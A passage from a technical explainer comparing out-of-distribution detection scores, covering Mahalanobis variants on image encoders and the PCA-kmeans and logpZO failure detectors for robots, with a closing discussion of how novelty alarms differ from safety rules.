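The two ResNet-50 encoders in the table have the same architecture, but because they were trained differently, plain Mahalanobis distance does much better than the neighbour score on one and no better than chance on the other. The two ViT encoders are even more alike. They started from the same pretrained network and differ only in the learning rate and image augmentation used in the last stage of training. The augreg2 version classifies ImageNet slightly more accurately, yet its miss rate with plain Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as high.

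The advice to match the distance to the training objective partly explains this. Contrastive training compares embeddings by direction, so one would expect a score that depends on length to do badly. But following the advice would mean using a cosine score for the contrastive ResNet-50, and Mahalanobis++ did slightly better than the cosine score. Knowing the objective helps an engineer decide whether to discard length, but not which distance to use afterwards.

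A more direct approach is to measure how well the shared covariance matrix fits. Müller and Hein take the squared relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, and average it over all directions. The value is 0 for a perfect fit.

| Encoder | Variance mismatch | Miss rate, Mahalanobis | Miss rate, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
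| ViT-B/16, "miil" training | 0.12 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 41.6 | 26.7 |

The mismatch can be used to correctly identify the augreg encoder as the one that doesn't need rescaling. It doesn't predict how much rescaling helps the others. The miss rate fell by 16.7 points for the miil encoder but only 4.5 for EVA02-B, which has a larger mismatch.

No rule in these studies reliably predicts which distance will work better. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a complete rule may be impossible, because even with one encoder the better distance depended on which unfamiliar images were tested, and nobody has those images in advance. Mahalanobis++ is the best default for an image classifier, but an engineer should still compare it with the neighbour score on inputs that resemble the training data but do not belong to it.

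### Two scores for robot failures

A robot's recordings usually have no class labels, so there are no class means. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used cluster centres instead, in a score that later papers call PCA-kmeans. They first reduced the embeddings to fewer coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then used k-means to group the embeddings from earlier runs of a task into clusters. The score of a new embedding is its L2 distance to the nearest cluster centre. Like the class-mean score, it works best when the points in each cluster spread about equally in every direction.

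Their system, Sirius-Fleet, applies the score to embeddings that a world model predicts for the near future, and calls a person if the average distance is too large. The threshold becomes looser as the robot needs less help. (The printed formula does the opposite, unless its variable is the share of time without human help, as in the accompanying graph.)

Sirius-Fleet also has a classifier that learns to recognize failures, using the moments before people stepped in as examples. The table shows the percentage overlap between the alarms and the interventions of a person who watched the robot throughout.

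| Task | Distance only | Failure classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a coffee mug | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 |
| Move an object to a cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Turn off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 |
| Turn off a tap | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Open a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 |

The two alarms together do much better than either alone on most tasks, so they evidently respond to different moments. The paper doesn't define the measure exactly. If it counts only the interventions that an alarm caught, adding a second alarm can never lower it, and the table doesn't show how many false alarms the second one adds.

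Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, proposed logpZO, which replaces the cluster centres with a trained network. An observation O consists of image embeddings and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The method has three steps:

1. Using successful demonstrations, train a network f to turn observations into random noise. For an observation O, noise Z from a standard normal distribution and a number s between 0 and 1, the network receives the point O + s(Z − O) and learns to predict Z − O.
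2. For a new observation, compute the noise estimate Z_O = O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length ‖Z_O‖² as the score. A high score means that the observation is unusual.

If Z is drawn independently of O, the score measures the network's error rather than the observation's probability. At s = 0 the network receives only O, and its best prediction of Z − O is −O, because the noise averages to zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar observation a score of 0. This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' explanation that Z_O resembles a sample of normal noise when the observation is familiar, so that its length indicates how probable the observation is. The score can still help detect unfamiliar observations, since the network's predictions are likely to be worse on them.

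The team tested both scores on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. For each score, they set an alarm threshold that changes during a run, and calibrated it on successful runs so that at least 95 percent of new successful runs should cause no alarm. They compared the two scores with seven others, using two measures of accuracy in familiar and altered settings. In simulation, logpZO was best in 9 of the 16 comparisons according to a figure caption, or 10 according to the text, and PCA-kmeans was best in none. On the real robots, logpZO was best in 7 of 12 comparisons and PCA-kmeans in 1.

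With the best score chosen separately for each setting, detection had an average balanced accuracy of only about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robots, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Any single score would be expected to have a lower average. The advantage of logpZO may not be general, because PCA-kmeans did better on two of the three tasks in the F1 comparison by Kapoor and colleagues.

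### Unfamiliar and unsafe

Xu and colleagues trained their scores only on successful runs, so failures tend to look unfamiliar. A dropped tool, for example, looks unusual if no tool fell in the training data. This no longer works when the training data include failures. Nakamura and colleagues taught a robot arm not to spill sweets using runs that included some spills. If an engineer used all of those runs as the reference set, a spill would count as familiar and would not trigger an alarm.

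The robot tests also produced false alarms. In one test, the robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. One of its two control policies still succeeded in 38 of 50 runs. But across the real-robot tests with unfamiliar starting conditions, thresholds from familiar settings made most of the scores perform worse, and some scores marked nearly every successful run as a failure. The researchers suggest that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from each new setting, but this is possible only when an engineer knows the setting in advance.

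A check for unfamiliar inputs and a rule about fire therefore respond differently:

| Scene | Check for unfamiliar inputs | Rule about fire |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar corridor without a fire | No alarm | No alarm |
| A fire like those in the training data | No alarm | Alarm |
| A harmless green towel | Alarm | No alarm |
| A fire in a new kind of building | Alarm | Uncertain |

The table applies when both alarms work as intended. A robot should have both because, as the last row shows, an alarm about an unfamiliar scene means that the fire rule's calibration may no longer hold. The robot should also respond differently to the two alarms. It should move away from a fire, but an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, so slowing down or asking a person, as Sirius-Fleet does, is more sensible than avoiding it.

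The fire rule and the check for unfamiliar inputs can fail together if they use the same encoder. If the encoder gives a new kind of fire almost the same embedding as a familiar empty room, the rule won't detect the fire and the check won't flag the input as unfamiliar.
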